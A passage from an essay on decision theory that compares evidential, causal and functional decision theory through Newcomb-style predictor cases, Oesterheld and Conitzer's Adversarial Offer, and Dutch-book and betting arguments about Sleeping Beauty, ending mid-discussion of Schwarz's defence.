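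Even so, both EDT and CDT sometimes fail. EDT fails when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, because an evidentialist who hasn't yet seen them would prefer to follow a theory that recommends taking one box whatever the boxes contain. In Satan's Apple, Meacham's case against CDT, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many, because God will expel her from Eden. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so CDT tells her to accept every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had adopted the strategy of accepting only the first 100, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

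Predictors give a causalist a simpler reason to change her theory. Suppose she learns on Monday that a 90% reliable predictor will scan her brain on Tuesday and offer her the two boxes on Wednesday. If she doesn't change, she will take both boxes and can expect $101,000. If she can bind herself now to take only one, the scan will probably detect this, and she can expect $900,000. CDT tells her to bind herself, even if it costs her up to $799,000, because doing so would help cause the million to be there.

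Now suppose the predictor scanned her on Sunday. Nothing she does on Monday can affect what he put in the box, so binding herself would only lose her the $1,000 in the other one, and she wouldn't do it even for free.

If she expects to play both kinds of game, on Monday she would most like to adopt the rule of taking one box when the scan comes after the change and both boxes when it came before. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses that name for the agent that a follower of CDT would write if it expected the new agent to face Newcomb's problem. A causalist can explain why the date matters, since a new rule can affect only later scans. But the rule she would choose isn't CDT, and if she had made the change a week earlier, she would now take one box in some games where she takes two.

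### Paying not to look

An evidentialist can also want to prevent her own later choice. In a game Wells calls Viewcomb, the player may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only how many boxes the player will take. A causalist looks and then takes both boxes, as she would have done without looking.

Once an evidentialist has looked, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the boxes are transparent. She can foresee this, so looking is a sign that the predictor expected her to take both and left one of them empty. If the predictor is 90% reliable, looking is worth $101,000 to her and not looking is worth $900,000 before the fee, which are the values EDT gives to two-boxing and one-boxing in the ordinary game. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published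 a theorem that it is never worth refusing free evidence before making a decision. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that deciding to look isn't itself evidence about what one will find, and for an evidentialist playing Viewcomb, deciding to look is strong evidence that one box is empty.

The causalist would pay $799,000 before the scan, and the evidentialist would pay the same before the look, to stop themselves from taking two boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, say it would be hypocritical for an evidentialist to hold this kind of inconsistency against CDT. The causalist and the evidentialist can each point to an event that explains the change of mind. The causalist's choice no longer affects the contents of the box after the scan, and the evidentialist's choice is no longer evidence about them after the look.

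Wells doesn't think Viewcomb proves that EDT is wrong. If the fee is small, an evidentialist who pays it is still much richer than a causalist. Someone who looked and took one box regardless of what she saw would do better than either of them, but Wells calls this insane, because it means leaving $1,000 behind even after seeing that the opaque box is empty. He attributes her wealth to good opportunities. A follower of FDT could reply that taking one box after seeing a million in it isn't obviously insane, since the million is there because she was predicted to take one box.

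### What self-approval is worth

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives the best case for letting a theory judge itself. We use decision theories to get what we want, so it is natural to judge them by how well they do this. But a theory may do well in some situations and badly in others, and we need a decision theory to weigh the good results against the bad. Using a rival theory would beg the question, so Pettigrew uses the theory being evaluated.

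He argues that a theory that forbids its own use can't be correct. If it were correct, its verdicts would be true, including the verdict that using it is impermissible. But someone who uses a correct theory always chooses permissible options, so it's hard to see how using it could be impermissible.

This argument is much less convincing when predictors are involved. Pettigrew's calculations are for cases in which the state of the world is independent of what people choose, and a theory affects how well they do only through the options they pick. A predictor with a brain scanner also responds to the theory people hold. A causalist can say that taking both boxes on Wednesday is right, even though being the sort of person on Tuesday who will do so loses money. Similarly, if a scanner fined everyone who believed that 7 + 5 = 12, the belief would lose them money but still be true.

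Passing the test doesn't show that a theory is good, either. Pettigrew points out that a theory that permits every option also permits its own use. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, passes as well. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that you don't know which decision you will face. You might face one in which every option gives you 0, so every theory you could adopt has the same worst case, and Maximin permits adopting any of them, including itself. Maximin still passes when Pettigrew adds a rule against choosing an option if another is never worse and sometimes better.

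The test can still eliminate theories. Pettigrew finds that ordinary expected utility theory passes, while a well-known theory for people who dislike risk fails, as do most of the theories he examines for people with imprecise probabilities. But the test doesn't help us choose between EDT and CDT. Meacham shows that both become self-recommending if we consider only people who can bind themselves. Such people still disagree about cases where the predictor made its forecast before they were born, even though each would approve of her own theory.

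### An offer that causalists accept

Losing money looks like a more objective kind of failure. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem don't lose any, since they usually leave $1,000 richer. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a causal decision theorist could keep all his money but chooses to hand some of it over.

In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. A buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy:

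| Seller expected him to buy | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |

Both of them believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer can't evade it by choosing at random. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so the expected value of buying is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and under EDT he should buy nothing.

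Under CDT, he uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 has money in it with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so under CDT he should buy a box.

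The expected loss of 25 cents is calculated from the probability that a box is full given that the buyer chooses it. EDT values acts this way, so a causalist may suspect that the figure assumes EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two sides disagree about what "expectation" means here. But a causalist would accept the same figure as a forecast about anyone else. If 1,000 people each buy a box, they will lose about $250 between them. The buyer will also accept the forecast about himself once he has paid, because he will then think that his box is probably empty.

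The buyer also loses by a more causal standard, which holds the contents of the boxes fixed and compares his result with what he would have got by acting differently. If he had bought nothing, he would have been 25 cents better off on average. By the same standard, two-boxers in Newcomb's problem gain $1,000 by their choice, so the causalist is in a weaker position here than in Newcomb's problem.

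But people who buy nothing do badly by this method too. The seller usually predicts that they will buy nothing, so both boxes are usually full. If her mistakes are divided equally between the boxes, box 1 contains $3 for 87.5% of the people who buy nothing, and buying it would have gained them an average of 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625. A causalist can say that these people gave up more than the buyers lost. An evidentialist will answer that the boxes were full only for people who weren't going to buy them, so the two are again disagreeing about who had which opportunities.

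### The causalist's replies

The seller needs to predict the causalist's choice only slightly better than a random guess, which would be right half the time. This weakens the objection that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 51% of the time, she can profit on average by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.04 in the box she predicts he won't buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people by looking for patterns in their moves. It had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, the seller could predict it perfectly if she had its code.

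A coin that the seller can't predict would help the buyer, but CDT never requires him to toss one. At most, he is indifferent between tossing it and taking a box. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one, and then CDT would advise him against tossing.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, questions whether CDT tells people to buy a box. He prefers a version of CDT on which a choice must have the highest expected utility when the person makes it. As the buyer settles on box 1, he becomes confident that it is empty and would rather have box 2. The same happens in reverse if he settles on box 2. If he settles on neither, he comes to think that both are full and wants to buy one. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect to make a profit, while an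 evidentialist makes nothing.

If the seller can foresee this, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing still seems better than buying a box, but he can understand the view that rationality gives no advice here. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that does give advice to people who are somewhat predictable.

They also describe a way for a causalist to refuse both boxes without becoming a one-boxer. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Neither box then seems worth $1. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, since this gains $1,000 on every set of probabilities. So a person could accept Oesterheld and Conitzer's claim that their case is a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT and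 still think two-boxing is right.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The second version of the offer replaces the expected loss with a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, and she hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay to cancel.

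On Monday, a causalist treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box, and he expects whichever one he buys to have a 25% chance of containing $3. He therefore expects to lose an average of 25 cents on Tuesday, so he pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid the choice. If he had refused both offers, he would have kept all his money, whatever was in the boxes.

A sure loss can be a fair objection even to someone who follows an unusual theory. In Pettigrew's example, a follower of Maximin twice chooses a certain gain of 1 over a gamble. The first gamble yields 3 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and the second yields 0 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't. She ends up with 2, but would have had 3 in any weather if she had taken both gambles. By Maximin's standard, it is wrong to choose an option that is certain to bring less than another, so she can't complain that the critic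 is judging her by a standard she doesn't accept.

A causalist likewise agrees that losing nothing is better than losing 20 cents. But he can say that on Monday he could not choose to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. Given that he was going to buy one, paying saved him an average of 5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidentialist who expected to become a causalist overnight would also pay. So Tuesday's purchase creates the problem, and anyone who thinks it is rational can regard Monday's payment as sensible insurance.

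He has a harder time explaining why he changes his mind here than in Newcomb's problem, where he can point to the scan. The seller made her prediction before either decision, and he learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday that would make buying a box more attractive. On Monday he expects to lose money on whichever box he buys, but on Tuesday he expects to gain by buying one, only because he now faces the choice. The evidentialist who pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light in Wells's coin-toss game also ends up with less than she could have had for certain, although she can at least say that seeing the light would have changed her evidence.

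He could avoid the certain loss by following the plan he would have chosen on Monday if he could have bound himself to it. That plan wouldn't include paying the 20 cents, because he is sure to do better by refusing both offers. But it might still include buying a box, since the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and he would then lose 25 cents on average. Following such plans also means that a trivial earlier decision can change what he should do later. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If his plan dates from his first decision, he should take one box, because on Thursday the scan was still to come. Without the peppermint offer, his first decision would have been on Saturday, and he should take both. Sticking to an earlier plan sometimes means choosing an act that now looks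 worse, so someone who always chooses what now looks best will sometimes abandon a better plan.

Schwarz's version of CDT has trouble with another case, from Gallow. A player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with, and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one before it. Suppose she takes A. If she is going to exchange it, A contains the bill and B contains nothing. If she is going to keep it, A contains nothing and B contains $100. Either way, exchanging makes her $100 better off before the $60 fee, so CDT recommends it.

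If the predictor is never wrong, she ends up with an empty box and loses $60. She could have taken the same box at the start for free. An evidentialist keeps her first box and breaks even. Schwarz admits that this looks worse for CDT than the seller's offer, but thinks the game favours evidentialists in a subtle way, as Newcomb's problem does. A causalist's first box usually contains a bill, while an evidentialist's is usually empty.

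Pettigrew has a more general reservation about arguments of this kind, because a theory that loses money in one series of decisions might make up for it in others. Some philosophers also think of a person at different times as something like a group of people. They don't think a loss to the group shows that any member chose badly.

### What a neutral visitor would think

People who pay to escape their own choices look foolish, and we might hope that someone with no decision theory could at least confirm this. Elga gives this role to Ms Neutra in *Newcomb University*. She concludes that Professor Causey should stop touching outlets that always shock him, and that what a device may have done last week is no reason for Professor Evidentia to shock her today. Causey is an expert in avoiding shocks, but he is the only one who keeps getting them. Children, first-year students and the building's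 cats mostly leave the outlets alone and come to no harm.

Elga lists several replies that Causey could make. One is that by the time he reaches an outlet, it is usually already set to shock him whatever he does, and touching it gets him the milder shock. Another is that perhaps he should try to become someone who leaves outlets alone, or find a job in another building, but that failing to do so would be his own fault rather than a fault in CDT. He could also say that Neutra is imagining ordinary outlets. Causey doesn't touch those when he knows what they are, and he was annoyed to learn that he had been touching them on the floor above for no reason. His opponents can answer that touching an ordinary outlet is foolish because people who touch one get shocked and people who don't aren't, and that the same is true of the outlets in Causey's case.

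Evidentia could say that she would sense in herself whatever the device detected when it predicted her choice. Once she took this into account, she would learn nothing more about last week from her choice, and under EDT she should put the stun gun down. She could also say that the audience sees the scene from the perspective of Neutra, who remembers whether she got any shocks last week. Evidentia doesn't know this, and everyone agrees that if she did, she shouldn't fire.

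Later in the play, an administrator rushes in and explains that the device scanned Neutra by mistake. Neutra must now decide whether to shock Evidentia. She goes through Evidentia's reasoning and raises the gun, but Evidentia asks her not to fire. Evidentia still thinks that shocking her is the rational and kind thing for Neutra to do. But she knows what happened to her last week, so from her point of view the shock would only hurt. An evidentialist can thus think it rational for someone else to follow her theory and still hope that they don't.

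Neutra would like a theory on which both professors are irrational, but the professors tell her that hardly any decision theorist holds such a theory. If Elga is right that the professors face essentially the same decision, Neutra's impartiality doesn't make her a reliable judge, because at least one of her verdicts must be wrong and she can't tell which from her reaction.

### Success in FDT's favourite cases

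FDT seems to avoid most of these problems. Agents who follow it take one box whether they decide before or after the scan, as long as the predictor is modelling their decision procedure, so they have no reason to commit themselves in advance. They don't need to pay to avoid looking into a box, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think they would refuse the seller's offer. Yudkowsky and Soares say we would expect an agent to get the most utility if it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, as FDT recommends.

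Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's followers do better. He thinks the answer depends on how we measure success, what situations people get into and what they care about. Someone already facing a blackmailer does better by paying a dollar than by letting him ruin her. Someone looking at two transparent boxes does better by taking both, whether or not one of them holds a million. FDT's followers do better if we also count the blackmail they avoid and the full boxes they find. Schwarz agrees that it is sensible to count these if we want to know which theory an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life overall. But he points out that an engineer would avoid FDT in a world where somebody was determined to punish its followers.

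Schwarz also thinks that an engineer could get many of FDT's benefits without using it. Suppose a woman called Twinky and her clone are arrested. If both stay silent, they each spend a year in prison, and if both confess, they each spend five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other spends ten years in prison. A selfish causalist confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does, and they each get five years. FDT tells her to stay silent, since her clone will probably reason the same way. But suppose Twinky follows CDT and cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence reduces their total sentence from ten years to two. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does. So she can stay silent without giving up CDT. Similarly, a causalist who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving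 in will refuse to pay blackmailers. Schwarz's ideal agent for a world like ours would be a causalist who cares about other people. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations hardly ever arise.

In another of his examples, FDT's followers seem to make themselves miserable. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that they would make his life wretched. He believes that his father faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather have a wretched life than none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. A causalist in his position stays childless and has a better life.

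One reader objected that the case is contradictory if the father was certain to make the same choice as his son, because a son who chose to remain childless wouldn't exist to make the choice. Schwarz answered that he meant the father would only probably make the same choice. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population than selfish followers of CDT, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather ask which theory gets better results in each of a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. CDT generally wins on this test, unsurprisingly, because it leaves out the blackmail that FDT's followers avoided and the boxes that were full because of what they would do. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his test is the better one.

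## Scoring anthropic beliefs by bets

Halfers and thirders disagree about a probability, and betting is a natural way to test one. Someone who is 80% sure that a fair coin will land tails should be willing to pay nearly 80 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it does, and at that price they will lose an average of about 30 cents a ticket. If we let Beauty bet on the coin and repeat the experiment many times to see which belief makes more money, her winnings will depend on how the researchers settle her bets, and the price she is willing to pay will depend on her decision theory as well as her credence.

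### Tickets on tails

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, she may pay c dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she ends up with one losing ticket after heads and two winning tickets after tails. Her average gain per experiment is

½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c

so she breaks even at a price of 2/3, or about 67 cents. Now suppose the researchers cancel and refund any ticket she buys on a Tuesday, so that only one ticket per experiment counts. Her average gain is then

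½ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c) = ½ − c

and she breaks even at 50 cents. Halfers and thirders can agree on both prices, because the sums use only the fairness of the coin and the number of tickets that count.

They may still disagree about what to pay on waking. If every ticket counts, a causalist ignores whatever she does at the other waking, since she can't influence it now. A ticket is therefore worth her credence in tails, which is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halfer. An evidentialist reasons that if she buys now, she also buys at the other waking if there is one, so she counts two tickets after tails. For an evidentialist halfer, buying is worth 1 − 1.5c, the same as the true average, and she will pay up to 2/3. For an evidentialist thirder, it is worth

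1/3 × (−c) + 2/3 × 2(1 − c) = 4/3 − 5c/3

and she will pay up to 80 cents. At a price of 75 cents she buys every time and loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. The causalist halfer has the opposite problem. At 60 cents she refuses tickets that would have gained her an average of 10 cents per experiment.

The same reasoning gives the prices each of them will pay when only Monday's ticket counts:

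| Highest price Beauty will pay | Every ticket counts | Only Monday's ticket counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder who follows CDT | 67 cents | 50 cents |
| Halfer who follows EDT | 67 cents | 50 cents |
| Halfer who follows CDT | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| Thirder who follows EDT | 80 cents | 67 cents |
| Break-even price | 67 cents | 50 cents |

Two of the four pairings get both prices right, one with a credence of 1/3 and the other with a credence of 1/2. An agent's purchases could not show which of the two it was using.

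The right-hand column also shows what is wrong with the popular advice that Beauty should act as if the probability of heads were 1/3 when bets pay out per waking and 1/2 when they pay out per experiment. The advice is handy for remembering the break-even prices, but it suggests that she has to change her belief when the researchers change the rules. A causalist thirder still gives heads a probability of 1/3 when only Monday's ticket counts. She pays 50 cents because she thinks heads and Monday is as likely as tails and Monday, and because a ticket makes no difference on a Tuesday. *Beauty and the Bets*, a 2024 LessWrong post by a halfer, criticises the advice on similar grounds. It argues that both camps can reach the right odds under both rules and disagree only about whether the extra waking belongs in the probability or in the payoff.

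"One ticket per experiment" is also ambiguous. Instead of cancelling Tuesday's ticket, the researchers could honour exactly one ticket if Beauty buys any. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents. If a causalist thirder expects to buy at her other waking, she thinks that buying now would gain nothing after tails and lose 40 cents after heads, so she prefers not to buy. If she expects not to buy at her other waking, buying now is worth 2/3 × $0.60 − 1/3 × $0.40, or about 27 cents. Either expectation gives her a reason to do the opposite, as in the Death in Damascus problem. The evidentialist halfer buys and makes an average of 10 cents.

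The difference between these rules matters again if Beauty's room is red on one day and blue on the other, in a random order. *Beauty and the Bets* points out that she could decide in advance to buy only in red rooms. She would then buy a ticket in half of the heads experiments and all of the tails experiments. If the researchers honour one ticket whenever she buys any, her average gain at a price of c is ½ − 0.75c, so she makes money at any price below 67 cents. If they cancel Tuesday's ticket, she breaks even at 50 cents and the plan doesn't help. The post says this strategy eludes thirders, but one reader replied that a thirder could follow it too.

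### Guaranteed losses

Philosophers have mostly argued about Beauty's bets by looking for a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, a paper whose title the later post shares, gave the best-known Dutch book against halfers. A bookie offers Beauty a $15 bet on tails at even odds on Sunday, and a $10 bet on heads at even odds whenever she wakes:

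| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | $15 |
| Monday's bet | $10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

If Beauty's credence in heads is always 1/2, each bet looks fair to her, and a tiny bonus would persuade her to accept. A causalist thirder also accepts Sunday's bet, but she refuses the others because she thinks she is twice as likely to lose as to win. Hitchcock has the bookie sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he knows no more than she does.

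Joseph Halpern argued that thirders face a Dutch book too. On Sunday, a thirder accepts a $15 bet on heads. On Monday, when she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, she accepts a bet that pays her $10 if the coin landed tails and costs her $20 if it landed heads. She loses $5 either way. But Briggs's thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), which contains a version of the 2010 paper "Putting a Value on Beauty", shows that the bookie has to deceive her. If he also offers the second bet on Tuesday, she gains $5 after tails. If she knows that he offers it only on Monday, she can infer the day from his offer, so her credence in heads rises to 1/2 and she refuses. Hitchcock had already made the same objection to this kind of book.

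Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, also doubted Hitchcock's argument but replaced it with another argument for 1/3. Their bookie tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet. On Lewis's version of the halfer view, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, so she will risk $20 on heads to win only $12. If she also made an even bet of $16 on tails on Sunday, she loses $4 however the coin landed. This book works against causalists and evidentialists alike, since she makes each bet only once. It doesn't work against double-halfers, who keep their credence at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, so it is really an argument against Lewis's account of how to learn what day it is.

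### Two ways of counting the wakings

An evidentialist halfer also avoids Hitchcock's Dutch book, as Frank Arntzenius had noticed. She refuses a waking bet because she expects that accepting it would win her $10 after heads and lose her $20 after tails, an average of −$5.

Briggs turned this observation into a general result. Let P be the probability Beauty gave an outcome on Sunday, N the number of times she wakes if it happens, and X what a bet then gains her at each waking. A thirder's credence in the outcome is proportional to P × N, and a causalist counts X once. A halfer's credence is P, and an evidentialist counts X once for every waking, which makes N × X. So a causalist thirder and an evidentialist halfer both accept a bet when

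Σ P × N × X > 0

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Briggs calls this "betting at thirder odds" and proves that anyone who does it is immune to Dutch books of this kind. The proof assumes that the wakings are indistinguishable and that Beauty is sure she will make the same choice at each of them.

The other two pairings go wrong because a causalist halfer leaves out N and an evidentialist thirder multiplies by it twice. Briggs also gives a Dutch book against the evidentialist thirder. On Sunday she makes an even bet of $15 on heads. At each waking she may accept a bet that costs her $20 after heads and pays her $5 after tails. She counts the $5 twice, so she values the bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = 0, and a small bonus persuades her to accept. Apart from the bonus, she loses $5 either way, because she wins $15 and loses $20 after heads, and loses $15 and wins $10 after tails.

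Briggs concludes that causalists should be thirders and evidentialists should be halfers, and reaches the same conclusion by scoring the accuracy of their beliefs. This result is useful to someone who has already chosen a decision theory. For anyone else, it makes the answer to Sleeping Beauty depend on the dispute between EDT and CDT, which also has no agreed measure of success.

Briggs has a reason unrelated to bets for preferring the thirder's rule. In a case Michael Titelbaum calls "Technicolor Beauty", a friend rolls a die on Sunday. If the result is odd, the friend shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday. If it is even, the order is reversed. The four combinations of heads or tails with odd or even are equally likely. If Beauty sees red paper, she can rule out only heads with even, which leaves one heads combination and two tails combinations. Many halfers update by ruling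 out outcomes in this way, so they would then give heads a probability of 1/3. The same happens if she sees blue, so looking at coloured paper turns these halfers into thirders about the coin. Briggs thinks that irrelevant details shouldn't have such a large effect.

### Bets that depend on the outcome

Hitchcock's argument assumes that Beauty's bets reveal what she believes. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, deny this. They accept that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, but they don't think she should believe that it does.

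In one of their examples, someone offers you a bet that a fair coin landed heads. If it landed tails, the money you are both using is real. If it landed heads, the money is perfectly forged. You know about this arrangement, but you can't tell which kind of money you have. You should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but win only worthless paper. Yet you are no less confident that the coin landed heads.

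Another example is closer to Beauty's. If a coin lands tails, you will receive two real offers of an even bet on heads. If it lands heads, you will receive one real offer and hallucinate another. You can't tell the difference, so an offer could be any of four things: the first or second real offer after tails, the real offer after heads, or the hallucination. Each has a probability of 1/4. For a stake of $10, accepting is worth

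¼ × (−$10) + ¼ × (−$10) + ¼ × $10 + ¼ × $0 = −$2.50

so you should refuse even odds, although your credence in heads is still 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb think Beauty's case is the same, except that she is asleep instead of hallucinating. In both of their examples, the size or existence of the bet depends on the outcome, and the person can't tell from the offer what the outcome was.

A thirder can agree about the hallucination and still deny that Beauty's case is the same. If you learned that the offer in front of you was real, you could rule out one of the four possibilities, and your credence in heads would fall to 1/3. Beauty knows that her offer is real because she is awake. A halfer will reply that she could never have found herself asleep, so waking rules nothing out. Draper and Pust also find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing. But the examples show that a person can bet at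 2 to 1 without having a credence of 1/3, as the evidentialist halfer does.

### When a false belief pays better

A person can also lose money for reasons that have nothing to do with their beliefs. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, was responding to a game by James Shaw in which a causalist thirder makes $200 but could have averaged $250 by always pressing the other button. Shaw took this as evidence against thirders. Conitzer answered with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days, forgetting each waking as usual, and presses Left or Right each time. Her reward depends on how many times she presses Right:

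| Times Beauty presses Right | Reward |
|---|---|
| Never | $200 |
| Once | $300 |
| Twice | $0 |
| Three times | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on the other two days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right now raises her reward from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. A causalist therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Halfers and thirders don't disagree here, since everyone thinks each of the three days is equally likely.

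Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads, Beauty plays the same game. After tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She always wakes three times, so everyone agrees that her credence in heads should be 99%, and with that credence a causalist still presses Right. But if she mistakenly thought tails was 99% likely, she would press Left. Always pressing Left averages 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201, while always pressing Right averages $99, so she would earn about twice as much with the wrong credence.

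Beauty can't coordinate with herself on other days, so Conitzer suggests looking only at "additive" games, in which nothing she does affects her later wakings or what she knows at them, and each choice adds a separate amount to her total winnings. The ticket game is additive if every ticket counts or if only Monday's does, but not if the researchers honour only one ticket however many she buys. Conitzer proves that a causalist thirder gets the highest possible average winnings in every additive game, while a causalist halfer sometimes doesn't. The proof works because a thirder gives each waking a credence proportional to the probability of the coin result that leads to it, and the average winnings weight each waking in the same way. A halfer divides that probability among all the wakings it leads to, so she gives too little weight to bets that she makes more than once.

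This supports causalist thirders much better than a single game could. Conitzer admits it doesn't settle the matter, partly because a halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should go by her present beliefs and no longer care what looked best on Sunday.

Conitzer also considers a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and gets her winnings in chocolate. What she does on other days no longer matters to her, so causalists and evidentialists would bet alike, and her bets would match her beliefs. A thirder would give up to two-thirds of a bar now for a whole bar if the coin landed tails, and a halfer would give up to half. But we would still have to decide which of them had bet well. If each stakes the most she would accept, the thirder breaks even over all the wakings, while the halfer breaks even if we average the wakings within each experiment and then average the experiments.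 A Beauty who doesn't care about other wakings has no obvious reason to prefer either way of averaging. Conitzer thinks such restrictive assumptions may make it impossible to learn much from her bets.

### Wakings that are alike but distinguishable

Briggs's two successful pairings always lead to the same bets when the wakings are indistinguishable. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a case where their bets differ. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

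Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should agree that each possibility has probability 1/3, since she always wakes twice and can see white only once. So she is 2/3 sure that the second coin landed on "opposite". The same is true if she wakes in a black room.

The bookie offers her a bet on Sunday that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if it landed on "opposite":

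| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | $22 | −$20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −$24 | $9 + $9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Everyone accepts Sunday's bet, which gains $1 on average. In a white room, a causalist expects the next bet to pay out 2/3 × $33 = $22, so she won't pay $24 for it. An evidentialist reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. She values accepting at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts in either room and, with Sunday's bet included, is certain to lose $2.

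The evidentialist counts the gains from black rooms but not all of the losses. If Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, accepting in the black room costs her $24. But in a white room she knows that this hasn't happened, so she ignores that loss. Conitzer explains that, from a causalist thirder's point of view, evidentialist halfers usually make two mistakes that cancel out. They count the effects of a choice several times, and they fail to give more credence to outcomes with more wakings. In the coloured rooms, they still make the first mistake, but the second doesn't arise.

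An evidentialist could reply that her choice in a white room is no evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, because if we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. An evidentialist could also avoid the loss by sticking to the plan that looked best on Sunday, when accepting the bets in white and black rooms was worth ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3. But she would then no longer be following EDT as philosophers usually understand it.

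Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, gives a case that causes trouble for many halfers whichever decision theory they follow. Beauty again wakes on both days. She sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and another on Tuesday, but can't tell the coins apart. Suppose she sees heads. Halfers who update by ruling out outcomes are left with heads twice, heads then tails, and tails then heads, all equally likely. They therefore think the probability that the coins match is only 1/3, and they would think the same if she saw tails. A causalist with this belief would sell tickets for 40 cents that pay $1 if the coins match. So would an evidentialist who expected to make the same choice whether she saw heads or tails. Each would lose an average of 10 cents a ticket. The coins match in half of all wakings and half of all experiments, so here we don't have to choose which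 to count. Halfers can avoid the loss by treating the present waking as a random selection from all of Beauty's wakings, which gives 1/2, but Conitzer shows that this leads to odd results elsewhere.

### Whether a causalist can complain about the losses

A causalist halfer who falls for Hitchcock's book has a familiar defence. Schwarz gives it in a 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. At each waking, Beauty may pay $40 for a bet that returns $100 if the coin landed heads. Her average winnings, as a halfer sees them, are:

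| | If Beauty bets on the other day | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bets now | −$10 | $10 |
| Doesn't bet now | −$20 | $0 |

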